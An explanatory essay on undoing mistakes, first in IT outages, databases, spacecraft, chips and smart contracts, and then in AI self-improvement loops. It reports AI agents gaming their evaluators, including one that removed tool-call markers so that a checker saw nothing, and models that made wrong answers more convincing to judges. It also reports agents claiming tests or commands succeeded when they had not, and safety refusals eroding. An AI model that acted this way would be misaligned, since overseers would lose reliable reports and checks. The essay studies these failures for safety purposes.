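On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC and restored the correct one 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* (2024). By then the faulty file had crashed machines around the world. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices* (Doan and Day, 2024) puts the number at 8.5 million.

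CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the fault passed its tests. The company's software looks for signs of attack by comparing activity on a computer with patterns that CrowdStrike sends out as data files, several times a day or more. One kind of pattern had 21 fields, but the program that read it received only 20 values. This caused no crashes for months because every test and every earlier pattern had a wildcard in the last field, which matches any value, so the program never tried to read the missing one. On 19 July, a new pattern required a specific value in that field. The program read past the end of its list of values, and Windows crashed.

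The corrected file could reach only machines that stayed online long enough to download it. Many crashed again each time they started. For those, someone had to start Windows in a special mode and delete the faulty file, and encrypted machines might also require a recovery key. CrowdStrike had completed the rollback in little more than an hour, and about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

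CrowdStrike did not release these pattern files in stages. If it had first sent this one to a random 1% of machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. It has since started releasing such files in stages, pausing to measure the effects before each larger group, and lets customers choose when to receive them.

Microsoft dealt with the other weakness, which was that the repair depended on the machine the fault had disabled. Help Net Security's *Windows 11 quick machine recovery* describes a feature that lets administrators send targeted fixes to computers that can't start normally. Microsoft is also moving security products out of the kernel, the core of Windows, where one faulty program can bring down the whole system.

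### When an AI agent deletes the data

AI agents add a further problem, because people may ask the system that made a mistake to repair it. In the Replit case of July 2025, the agent told Jason Lemkin that he could not recover his database, but he was able to because the platform kept copies that did not depend on the agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing that the platform would automatically separate customers' development databases from their live ones.

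Vanlightly describes a second case from that month with a worse outcome. A user asked Google's Gemini command-line agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent treated it as a success. It then moved the files one by one to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to undo the operation, the agent searched for the folder, which had never been created.

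The agent's record of events was wrong, so a plan for reversing them was based on false information. Knight's engineers were similarly misinformed when they removed the working code. Vanlightly concludes that recovery should not depend on the agent, and recommends borrowing from database design. A system can write every operation to a log before carrying it out, add new versions of data instead of overwriting old ones, and keep backups that the agent can read but not change. If an agent has permission to delete the backups, it can make a recoverable mistake permanent, as nearly happened at PocketOS.

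### Compensating transactions

When an earlier state cannot be restored, it may still be possible to compensate for the error. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem made this idea precise in *Sagas* (1987). Databases normally treat a group of related operations as a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. To guarantee this, the database may lock the data involved until the transaction ends. If the transaction lasts hours or days, other users who need that data would have to wait.

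Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting such a job into a sequence of short transactions, T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, which they called a saga. Each releases its data when it finishes. The programmer also writes a compensating transaction Cᵢ for each step that might need reversing. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Suppose a travel agent's software books a flight, then a hotel, then finds that no car is available. It cancels the hotel and then the flight. The customer ends up without a trip, which is acceptable, but the cancellations do not fully restore the earlier state. The airline may have turned another traveller away while the software held the last seat. Garcia-Molina and Salem's saga method, which reverses completed steps in this way, does not find and correct decisions that others made because of a step that was later reversed.

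Compensation can fail. If the code that cancels the hotel booking has a bug, the saga can neither finish nor go back. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest keeping an alternative version of the code or calling in a person. They also consider actions that are awkward to reverse, such as sending a cheque, which a stop-payment order can cancel if the bank has not yet paid it.

These remedies work when someone can give the affected person something of roughly equal value. A refund is adequate because it replaces money with money. But a hospital can't make people forget the leaked medical records they have read, and no payment replaces a patient who has died. Other actions can be compensated for, but nobody knows the price in advance. Knight could get rid of its unwanted shares only by trading again at the market price, which cost it $460 million. Designers therefore try to put any step that has no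 good compensation after all the steps that might fail. For example, a shop checks the payment before it sends the parcel.

### Spacecraft

Engineers can't retrieve a distant probe for repair, but they can usually change its software by radio, so keeping the radio link open is one of their main concerns. On 21 July 2023, NASA's controllers sent Voyager 2 a faulty series of commands that turned its antenna two degrees away from Earth. The probe was almost 20 billion kilometres away and could no longer receive ordinary instructions. As in the CrowdStrike outage, the mistake had broken the channel that would normally carry the correction.

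Voyager 2's designers had prepared for a misaligned antenna. Several times a year, without instruction from the ground, the probe resets its orientation so that the antenna points at Earth. The next reset was due on 15 October, but normal contact resumed on 4 August, after an especially powerful transmission from NASA's station in Canberra got through despite the misalignment. The signal took 18.5 hours to reach the probe.

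The scheduled reset works even if no one knows what went wrong, whereas Knight's and CrowdStrike's repairs required someone to know. Voyager 2 also carries duplicates of important parts, and has relied on its backup radio receiver since the main one failed in 1978. The Viking 1 lander on Mars had no comparable way to recover. In November 1982, controllers sent it new instructions for charging its batteries, which overwrote the data it used to aim its antenna, and they never regained contact.

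Duplicate parts help only if they fail for different reasons. When Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket flew in June 1996, its two guidance computers ran identical software taken from Ariane 4. The new rocket flew a faster path, and a number became too large for the space the program allowed for it. The backup computer shut down, and the main one followed within a tenth of a second for the same reason. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight. Like Power Peg, the code had been harmless until it ran under new conditions. The official inquiry, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, found that the failed calculation served no purpose after lift-off on Ariane 5 and that a simulation with the new rocket's flight path could have exposed the fault.

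Eliezer Yudkowsky has compared building advanced AI to launching a probe that engineers can't retrieve. How well the comparison holds depends partly on how much engineers could still change after launch.

### Chips

A chip factory prints a circuit onto silicon through a set of patterned masks. Correcting the circuit means making new masks and starting another production run, which takes months and, for the most advanced chips, costs millions of dollars. Intel had a worse problem in 1994, because it had already sold many Pentium processors with an error in the circuit. The processor divided numbers using a built-in table, and five of the table's entries were missing. For example, dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

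Intel estimated that about one in nine billion random divisions would be wrong. A test of a billion random divisions would have had only about an 11% chance of finding the fault. Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could show they needed one, then gave in and offered them to everyone. It set aside $475 million to cover the costs.

Proof can cover cases that testing is unlikely to reach. An engineer states mathematically what division should do, then uses a computer to help prove that the circuit does this for every possible pair of numbers. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (2009), by Roope Kaivola and colleagues at Intel, describes how proof became the main method of checking the design of the part of the chip that carries out calculations, and replaced much of the usual testing.

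Other faults arise in the factory or through wear, and a proof about the design doesn't cover those. Manufacturers leave a safety margin by setting the clock slower than a typical chip could manage, so that chips still work when they are hot or several years old. Memory chips contain spare rows, which the factory connects in place of defective ones. Since the mid-1990s, Intel's processors have also accepted small corrections to their internal instructions, which the computer loads each time it starts. These corrections can work around some design faults but can't rewire the circuit.

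Most chip designs do not work properly the first time. In a 2024 survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, only 14% of chip projects reached production without revising the first version of the silicon. That first version is very expensive to make, but chip companies can usually bear the revisions because they find most of the faults in sample chips, before customers have any.

### Smart contracts

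A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together. It can hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. Once the code is in place, nobody can change it, including its authors, unless they built in a way to replace it. Anyone can also read the code, so an attacker may find a fault that would almost never occur by chance and use it to take all the money.

Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, introduced such a contract in 2020 to collect deposits from people who help run the network. It now holds tens of millions of ether, Ethereum's currency. *End-to-End Formal Verification of Ethereum 2.0 Deposit Smart Contract* (2020), by Daejun Park, Yi Zhang and Grigore Rosu of the company Runtime Verification, describes their effort to prove the contract correct before its release. They first proved that the method for recording deposits was sound, then that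 the compiled program, which the network's computers run, carried it out properly. The second step mattered because some of the bugs they found came from the compiler, the tool that translates the programmer's text into that program, and could not have been found by reading the text.

The contract is also deliberately simple. It accepts and records deposits but has no function for paying them out, so there is less code to prove correct and fewer ways to attack it.

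The company Parity took fewer precautions with a contract that provided shared code for hundreds of digital wallets. Parity had introduced it in July 2017 to repair a flaw that thieves had just exploited. The new contract had no owner, and in November a user claimed ownership and then deleted it. The wallets depended on its code, so about 514,000 ether became inaccessible, and nobody has been able to recover it. A proof would have helped only if someone had thought to require that strangers could not take ownership.

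Ethereum's users can still reverse a loss if enough of them agree. In 2016, after an attacker took about 3.6 million ether from an investment fund called The DAO, most of the network adopted new software that moved the money to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. A minority refused and continued with the original record as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic. Parity's supporters proposed a similar rescue, but it did not get enough support.

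Many developers now include a way to replace a smart contract's code. This makes it possible to fix mistakes, but whoever controls the key that authorizes replacements can also steal the money. A common compromise is to announce each change a few days before it takes effect, so that users who distrust it can withdraw their money. CrowdStrike's customers had accepted a similar risk without the delay, since the channel that delivered quick protection could also deliver a faulty file.

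### Cost and pace

*They Write the Right Stuff* (Charles Fishman, 1996) describes an extremely careful way of working, used by the group that wrote the Space Shuttle's flight software. Some 260 people maintained about 420,000 lines of code on a budget of $35 million a year. The last 11 versions had contained 17 errors in total, while Fishman expected about 5,000 in commercial software of similar complexity. To add satellite navigation, the group changed 1.5% of the program, and the specification for that change was 2,500 pages long.

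Proving software correct has also taken a lot of work. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009) that designing and writing the core of a small operating system took about 2.2 person-years. Proving that its 8,700 lines did what the specification required took about 20, roughly nine times as long, though this included work on tools that later projects could reuse. These figures are old, and better tools reduce the work a proof requires.

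Few online services could justify this. Google gives the example of a service with $1 million in revenue that could raise its reliability from 99.9% to 99.99%. If every request is worth the same, the improvement is worth $900, so a team that spends more than that loses money. For a $1 billion probe, cutting the chance of total loss by the same 0.09 percentage points would be worth $900,000, without counting the years scientists would wait for a replacement.

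The time and cost of a correction vary a good deal within each field as well as between them:

| What needs correcting | How long a correction takes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Online service | Under a day for most teams | The old version or a patch |
| Probe's software | Days to months | A working radio link and spare memory |
| Chip already designed | Months | New masks and another production run |
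| Probe's hardware | Usually impossible | A backup part on board, or another mission |
| Contract with fixed code | Usually impossible | A new contract, or agreement across the network |

Engineers can sometimes repair the software of a machine that nobody will touch again, as they did with Voyager 1. In November 2023, the probe began sending unreadable data. Engineers traced the fault to a single chip that held about 3% of the memory of one of its computers. They could not replace the chip, and no free stretch of memory was large enough for all the code it had held. They divided the code into pieces, stored these in gaps elsewhere, and adjusted the references so that the pieces still worked together. In April 2024 they sent the first part of the repair, and two days later the probe returned readable information about its own condition. Getting to this point took five months, and the engineers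 had to wait 45 hours for a reply to each attempt.

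## What happens when the loop cannot see its own errors?

Voyager 1's engineers knew the probe had a fault because its data had become unreadable. An improvement loop may give no such warning. It reverts to an earlier version only when some measurement gets worse, so a harmful change that raises the score or leaves it unchanged stays in the system, and later rounds build on it. The same problem is the basis for the argument that trial and error could fail for AI development as a whole.

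### Lucky scores

Suppose a model answers 70% of all possible questions correctly, and the loop tests it on the same 100 questions in every round. The agent tries 50 edits, each of which changes which questions the model gets right but not its overall accuracy. The scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, so the best of the 50 will be around 80. A keep-or-revert loop that starts with a score of 70 would adopt about three of these worthless edits and report a gain of about 10 points. The final version would score about 70 again on 100 new questions, because the gain came from luck on the old ones.

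*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this effect in loops where small Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions. When a loop reused the same 16 test questions, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 questions it had never used. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of the rewrites the loops could choose from were real improvements.

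The effect was starker when a newer model started from an instruction that was already good. The table gives averages over four runs.

| Task | Questions reused | Gain the loop reported | Gain on unused questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type | 16 | 12.5 points | −2.2 points |
| Sorting questions by type | 256 | 5.4 points | 4.3 points |
| Sorting bank customers' queries | 16 | 14.1 points | 0.0 points |
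| Sorting bank customers' queries | 256 | 3.3 points | 1.8 points |

A lucky score can also block later progress. In the example above, the script scored 80, but its true accuracy is 70%. An edit that raised true accuracy to 75% would usually score below 80, so the loop would discard it about nine times in ten. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Their results are consistent with it, but they could not isolate the size of its effect.

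Hu and Tang's remedy is to score the starting version and the current one on 64 questions that the loop has never used for selection. This removed the bias on average and took a tenth as many evaluations as the loop's own testing, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Fresh questions make the measurement of progress less biased, but they do not necessarily lead to better edits. In the one setting where Hu and Tang drew new questions every round, the final gain was no larger, and none of the stricter acceptance rules they tried beat the simple one over whole runs.

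With a large test set, false acceptances can be common and still do little damage. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, ran loops of 200 rounds in which a language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies forest land. Each loop reused the same 2,000 or 10,000 test examples. Under the worst rule, 20.7% of the adopted changes were false acceptances, meaning they brought no improvement on unused data. With 2,000 examples, adopting the best-scoring change in each round raised accuracy by 7.04 percentage points, compared with 7.02 for a rule with a statistical certificate that made no false acceptances. Under the certified rule, the proposing model receives only the decision on whether a change was adopted, not its score, which limits how closely later proposals can adapt to the test examples.

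The false acceptances did little harm because only accuracy mattered in this experiment. The final accuracy would have been the same even if some of the adopted changes had also leaked data or weakened a safety check.

### Passing the test without doing the task

Fresh questions do not help when the test measures the wrong thing. Suppose an agent can solve 20 tasks but exceeds the test's time limit on every one, so it scores 0. An update lets it finish one task in time but makes it fail another altogether. Its score rises to 1, while the number of tasks it can solve falls to 19. After ten such updates, its score is 10, but it can solve only half of the original 20 tasks. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that every accepted update can go wrong in this way, even if the gate applies the time-limited test perfectly and nothing in the system is trying to cheat. It recommends occasionally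 repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit.

Agents can also exploit the test more directly. An appendix to *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a run meant to stop agents from reporting tool calls they had not made. When its input was very long, the Claude model inside the agents sometimes wrote out a command and its results as plain text without running anything. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it had not run them. The researchers had the agents' code insert special markers whenever a tool ran. An agent lost points if those markers appeared in the model's own text, because that meant the model was imitating a tool call.

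Agent 96 scored 1.67 out of 2 by partly solving the problem. Its ancestors had tried measures such as deleting invented tool results from the output. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. The second removed the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the checker had nothing to detect. A loop that adopts the highest-scoring agent would have chosen agent 114 over agent 96. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the code was visible.

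That is a single case from 2025. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) measured the effect over repeated runs. The study trained a language model on its own answers to school mathematics problems, rewarding answers accepted by a judge, also a language model, that could not see the correct solutions. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, but the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

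To find out why, the study gave the model's wrong answers to a copy of the judge from before the training. This copy accepted 65% of the wrong answers the model gave at the start and 89% of those it gave after one round. For a larger model, acceptance rose from 44% to 93%. The models had learned to make their mistakes more convincing. When the study instead rewarded agreement with the known answer, accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the judge's approval barely changed.

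Checking answers with a second judge gives less protection than one might hope. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) found that judges from other model families, and even a strict panel of three, also accepted many of these wrong answers. Models seem to share enough weaknesses that an answer tuned to fool one will often fool the others. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found a similar pattern. A judge's acceptance of answers to held-out problems rose from 57% to 91%, but accuracy did not detectably improve. Results were worse with weaker judges, and one small model's accuracy fell to 9% with one judge and 2% with another.

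More capable agents may find weaknesses in an evaluator sooner. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a self-improving research agent, reports four cases in which strong models exploited a lenient scorer, usually within one iteration. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) reports that, over 123 rounds of developing skills for a robot, the loop exploited errors in the evaluator by default. It predicts that a more capable agent would do so faster, and recommends keeping a set of tests that the loop has never used to select changes.

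Some evidence suggests that such tests can have the opposite effect. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran AIDE², the system with the hidden evaluation mentioned earlier, for eight days, during which it proposed 99 rewrites and adopted seven. They then tested the agents on an unrelated task, speeding up small programs for graphics processors, and checked whether each speed-up remained when the program ran as part of a real training job. The original agent's speed-ups failed this check in 55% of 38 cases. The final agent's failed in 32%, compared with 39% for an agent that people had developed over two years.

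The loop had never selected for this improvement. A plausible reason for it is that hidden grading favours habits that carry over to unseen conditions, since tricks tuned to the visible score don't help. But the improvement was about nine cases out of 38 in a single run, and Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which rewrites caused it. They also warn that one noisy comparison can lead the loop to adopt a worse agent and derail the search that follows.

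### Changes to the evaluator

The final AIDE² agent also altered part of its own evaluation. The scoring script for one task crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed, and the agent added a patch that kept the failure from spreading. The agent repaired the script rather than exploiting it, but scores from before and after the patch came from slightly different tests.

A change that makes the evaluator worse can be very hard to remove, because the changed evaluator is then used to score any attempt to undo it. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 test questions right, and an edit makes the scoring code skip 20 questions that the model always gets wrong. The same model now gets 60 out of 80, or 75%. The score has risen by 15 points, so the loop adopts the edit. If the agent later proposes restoring the 20 questions, the score falls to 60% and the loop rejects the proposal.

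Koch regards this as a general difficulty for systems that revise their own standards. Judging a change requires a criterion that stays fixed during the judgment, so a change to the criterion itself must be judged by another standard. The system can use the old criterion, but that may be what needed correcting.

An evaluator can also go wrong without anyone rewriting it, if the loop keeps retraining it. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) tested this with self-driving software. Each round of training produced a new version of the driving policy, and a critic, a model that scores driving, decided whether to keep it. A sealed judge, which the loop could not influence, scored the same versions in a city they had not trained on. The gap between the critic and the sealed judge was about twice as large when the loop updated the critic with the critic's own labels as when it used true labels (0.095 against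 0.045). The self-labelling critic kept one new version in every run, and each was worse than the one it replaced. The sealed judge rolled back all 15 candidates.

In a second experiment, on robots handling objects, training did produce real gains, but the loop's own judge kept one version that scored worse on the sealed test and rolled back three that scored better. A poor judge can therefore cause needless rollbacks as well as missed ones.

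One defence is to compare every new evaluator with a fixed reference, as the Red Queen Gödel Machine does. In this system, the evaluators evolve along with the agents. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* still found a weakness. The panel that scored the system's proof-writing agent included the grader that had evolved alongside it. The agent beat a human-designed version when that grader was on the panel, but the two scored about the same without it, at 4.03 and 4.08.

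As a further safeguard, Pu and colleagues describe rescoring earlier candidates under the revised criteria. This makes old and new scores comparable, and in the example above it would show that the model had not improved. Rescoring cannot show that the new criteria are good, which still requires evidence from outside the loop.

### Safety drift

Most loops select for ability, so a system can lose other qualities without its score falling. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they learn from ordinary work. They had a coding agent built on a large Qwen model work through software bugs for three rounds and summarise useful strategies from its past attempts. They then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies.

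| | Without the strategies | With the strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Carried out the harmful request | 0.6% | 20.6% |

The two tests used the same model weights and differed only in the accumulated advice, which came from fixing bugs. A gate that counted fixed bugs would not have rejected that advice.

Shao and colleagues also examined models that had changed their own weights by training on tasks they made up. Safety declined in every one. For two of the smaller models, the researchers repeated the training for 200 steps and measured safety every ten. Safety fell gradually, so there was probably no single bad step for a loop to undo. Another agent, which operates a computer through its screen, stopped avoiding phishing websites after it trained on its own failures.

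An agent can learn the wrong lesson from its memory even when every entry is accurate. In another experiment, the researchers wrote 40 short histories of past actions and the feedback on them, then gave each to an agent along with a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time chose actions that had earned good feedback before, against the interests of the user or the business. A customer service agent might offer refunds that nobody had requested because earlier refunds had pleased customers.

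These models date from 2025, and the sharp fall in refusals comes from a single model, so the figures may not hold for current systems. The AIDE² result also suggests that drift in a bad direction isn't inevitable. But passing a safety test would be weaker evidence than it looks, because recent models often suspect they are being tested.

### Removing an inherited fault

Such drift is easiest to undo when it is confined to memory. Deleting the coding agent's stored strategies would bring back its refusals, since the same model had refused when Shao and colleagues tested it without those strategies. But it would also delete what the agent had learned about fixing bugs. To keep the useful strategies, someone would have to work out which ones had weakened the refusals, and the harm may come from several in combination.

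A fault in a model's weights is harder to remove because it isn't stored as a separate entry that can be deleted. Training spreads what a model learns across numbers that also encode its other abilities. Further training might suppress the fault, but the dependable way to remove it is to restore a version of the model from before the fault appeared.

Suppose each of ten training rounds adds 2 points to a model's score. A fault enters in round 3, and someone discovers it after round 10. Going back to the weights from round 2 removes the fault but also 16 points of progress, at most 2 of which came from the faulty round. Before the laboratory repeats the other seven rounds, it has to change the acceptance gate, because the gate passed this fault and could pass a similar one.

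Generated training data can spread a fault to other models. If the model from round 5 wrote examples that were used to train a second model, restoring an earlier version of the first does not fix the second. Someone has to find every dataset the faulty versions produced and every model trained on those datasets, including models at other organisations if the data was public.

For robots, some of the damage may be physical. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an automatic check on whether a robot has grasped an object, which can miss anything its sensors do not register. If the check misses a fault, training reinforces the faulty movement and the robot carries it out. Restoring the old software stops the movement but does not repair what the robot has broken.

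Researchers have studied how to keep faults out much more than how to remove them later. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found that most of the work concerns what an agent may store, when it may use it, and how to contain a failure locally. The review found little evidence on repairing the versions that inherited a fault, or on what happens when the agent starts learning again after a repair.

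Part of the reason is that a repair is harder to demonstrate than an attack. One success shows that an attack works, but evidence of a repair has to cover every place where the fault could act again. A system that blocks a harmful action once may still have the memory or weights that led to it. Chen and colleagues therefore want researchers to let the agent resume learning after the repair and check over many further updates whether the fault returns in the agent or its descendants.

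## How much more risk is acceptable when a change can be undone?

Since repairs to an inherited fault may fail, the people running an improvement loop have to decide what chance of a fault they will accept before they adopt a change. For a single decision, a short calculation gives this limit, which can be hundreds of times higher when they can undo a mistake than when they can't.

### The acceptance threshold

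Suppose a change brings a gain *g* if it is good and a permanent loss *L* if it is an error. The probability of an error is *p*, and rejecting the change brings neither gain nor loss. The expected value of adopting it, which is the average of the two outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*. This is positive when

*p* < *g*/(*g* + *L*)

If the gain is 1 and the loss is 1,000, the change is worth adopting only if *p* is below 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

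Now suppose the operators catch and undo a share *q* of errors. Each of these errors still causes a loss *c*, which includes the work of undoing it and any harm done in the meantime. The average loss from an error falls from *L* to *qc* + (1 − *q*)*L*. The table shows the effect when *c* is 1.

| Share of errors caught and undone | Average loss per error | Highest acceptable *p* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.1% |
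| 90% | 100.9 | 1.0% |
| 99% | 10.99 | 8.3% |
| 99.9% | 2.0 | 33% |
| All | 1 | 50% |

When the operators catch 99% of errors, the 1% that escape account for 10 of the 10.99 points of average loss. Eliminating the loss from rollback would raise the limit on acceptable risk only from 8.3% to 9.1%, but halving the number of errors that escape would raise it to 14.3%.

The limit also determines how much testing a change needs. A laboratory that relies on its record with similar changes needs about 3,000 in a row without an error to be 95% confident that *p* is below 0.1%. It needs 35 for a limit of 8.3% and five for a limit of 50%.

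These figures assume that the errors that escape are no worse than the ones people catch, which is doubtful because a loop tends to miss the harms that its tests do not measure. If the 1% of errors that escape are ten times as harmful as assumed, the limit falls from 8.3% to 1.0%. Needless rollbacks, like several in the robot-training loop described earlier, also lower the limit. If operators mistakenly undo a fifth of the good changes, and each mistake causes the same loss as undoing a bad change, the limit falls from 8.3% to 5.2%.

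### Errors that become permanent with time

Many errors are reversible only for a while. Suppose an undiscovered error becomes permanent at a constant rate *h* and someone finds it at a constant rate *d*. Whichever happens first settles the matter, so the share of errors that become permanent is

*h*/(*h* + *d*)

If errors take 100 days on average to become permanent and people take 10 days on average to find them, *h* is 0.01 per day, *d* is 0.1 per day, and the permanent share is about 9%. With the gains and losses above, the highest acceptable *p* is then 1.1%. Cutting the average detection delay from 10 days to one lowers the permanent share to 1% and raises the limit to 8.4%, almost eight times as high, without any improvement in the changes themselves.

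The formula assumes that discovery leads immediately to a successful repair, that repairs do not get harder over time, and that the two rates are constant and independent. The rates are not independent if, for example, a bad edit damages the logging code, because the damage both delays discovery of the edit and destroys the records needed to repair it.

Assuming constant rates is often wrong as well. Railway's customers have a fixed 48 hours to cancel a deletion. If they take ten days on average to notice a mistake, about 82% of mistakes become permanent. With a fixed window of 100 days, about 0.005% would, compared with 9% if the window varied at random around the same average. To set a limit, operators therefore need to know how early the first losses could occur as well as the average time to permanence.

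### Option value

So far the only choices have been to adopt a change or reject it, but often we can also wait and decide with better information. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that the option to wait can be worth a lot when one of the choices is irreversible. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year.

Suppose a company can build a dam in a wild valley this year or next, and nobody can restore the valley afterwards. The dam would be worth 10 in the first year and 60 over all later years. By next year, a survey will show whether the untouched valley is worth 100 or nothing over those later years. The two outcomes are equally likely.

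| Plan | Average value |
|---|---|
| Build now | 70 |
| Never build | 50 |
| Wait, ignore the survey and build next year | 60 |
| Wait and follow the survey | 80 |

A company that forgot about the survey would build now. If the company waits for the survey, half the time it learns that the valley is worthless and builds, for a value of 60, and half the time it leaves the valley alone, for a value of 100. The average is 80, which is 10 more than the value of building now.

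This extra value of keeping a choice open is called option value. Economists measure it in two ways, and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how they are related. Arrow and Fisher's measure, quasi-option value, is what the information is worth to someone who has already decided to wait, which in this example is 80 − 60 = 20. The measure named after Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck is the net advantage of waiting, which is 80 − 70 = 10. The two measures differ by the first year's income from the dam.

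If the company could remove the dam and restore the valley at a cost *r*, building now would be worth 90 − *r*/2 on average, because the company would pay for removal only half the time. Building now would then be better than waiting whenever *r* is below 20. It would also be better if no survey were coming. As the OECD notes, the argument for waiting requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

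By the same reasoning, an improvement loop could adopt edits to a private script at once but hold back an edit that would send data to outsiders until further tests are complete.

Waiting can reduce the choices available later. Sunstein (2008) uses climate change as an example in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so a government that waits for certainty before cutting emissions may no longer be able to avoid the damage. Sunstein compares early cuts to buying a financial option, because the government pays now for the ability to limit a loss later and may not need it.

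### When irreversibility does not call for more caution

The dam is an all-or-nothing choice. In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) proved that for such choices, expecting better information can only make the irreversible option less attractive, because the information can help only someone who hasn't yet committed.

When people choose how much to commit, the effect can disappear or reverse, but Epstein gives two examples in which the usual intuition holds. A planner who can turn farmland into highways but not back should pave less if better information is coming. A manufacturer that can order machines early at a low price or later at a higher one should also order fewer early.

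Saving works differently, because the prospect of learning more can lead people to spend more now, even though spending is irreversible. Suppose a person divides a fixed sum between spending now and saving, and will learn more about the return on their savings before deciding how much to spend next. Money spent now is gone, which is a reason to spend less while they wait. Better information also makes their future more secure, which is a reason to spend more now. The result depends on relative risk aversion, a number that describes how strongly someone dislikes gambling with a given share of their wealth. When better information is coming, the person saves more if this number is below 1, the same amount if it is exactly 1, and less if it is above 1.

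Epstein's general test uses *J*, the best expected result that a person can reach after a first commitment of size *x*, given the probabilities they then assign to each possible state of the world. Better information raises the best *x* if the benefit of a slightly larger commitment, ∂*J*/∂*x*, is a convex function of those probabilities (one that curves upwards), and lowers it if the function is concave. If the function is neither, better information can raise or lower the best *x*.

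The exceptions seem fairly narrow. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher later found, in *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking*, that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had recognised. A working-paper version, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, reports that the case fails when people are unwilling to shift consumption between periods, which fits Epstein's savings example. It holds when information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility. The choice of whether to keep a checkpoint in a self-improvement loop seems likely to meet that condition, because knowing about a fault is worth more to someone who can still remove it.

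### The costs of waiting

A more practical objection is that caution can also cause irreversible losses. Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. If an oil project starts five years late, nobody gets the oil when they would otherwise have had it. Money can also be irretrievable once it is spent on specialised equipment, such as the OECD's example of a fishing fleet that its owners can't readily convert to another use. A laboratory is in a similar position if it builds a data centre for one kind of training and then has to stop that training.

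The acceptance threshold can include such costs. If rejecting a change causes a loss *w*, adopting it is better when

*p* < (*g* + *w*)/(*g* + *L*)

With a gain of 1 and a permanent loss of 1,000, a loss of 100 from waiting (*w*) raises the limit from 0.1% to 10.1%. Leaving *w* out assumes the present situation is free of risk, which it rarely is. Sunstein warned in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that there are sometimes irreversible harms on all sides. In *Paralyzing Principle*, he concluded that a rule requiring precautions against every risk would forbid every option, including doing nothing.

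In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies this objection to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that a superintelligence with safe goals could cure ageing and most illness. In his simplest calculation, people now alive have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, unless it kills everyone at once. Success would add 1,360 years and failure would take away 40, so the threshold is 1,360/1,400, or 97%. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 20/60, or 33%.

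Few people would start with a 97% risk if a short delay could make it much smaller. Bostrom therefore also calculates how long to wait when safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays for the version that counts all years of life equally:

| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 95% initial risk |
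|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it to 18%. In that year about one person in 40 dies of other causes, which cancels almost all of the benefit. If the risk starts at 50%, waiting a year lowers it by 5 percentage points, so waiting is clearly better.

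Bostrom also models a case in which developers can test a finished system before releasing it. Their best strategy is to decide as the results come in, releasing the system early if it keeps passing and continuing to work on it if it keeps failing. Being able to wait for results is another example of option value, and it helps only if the developers are willing to act on a failed test.

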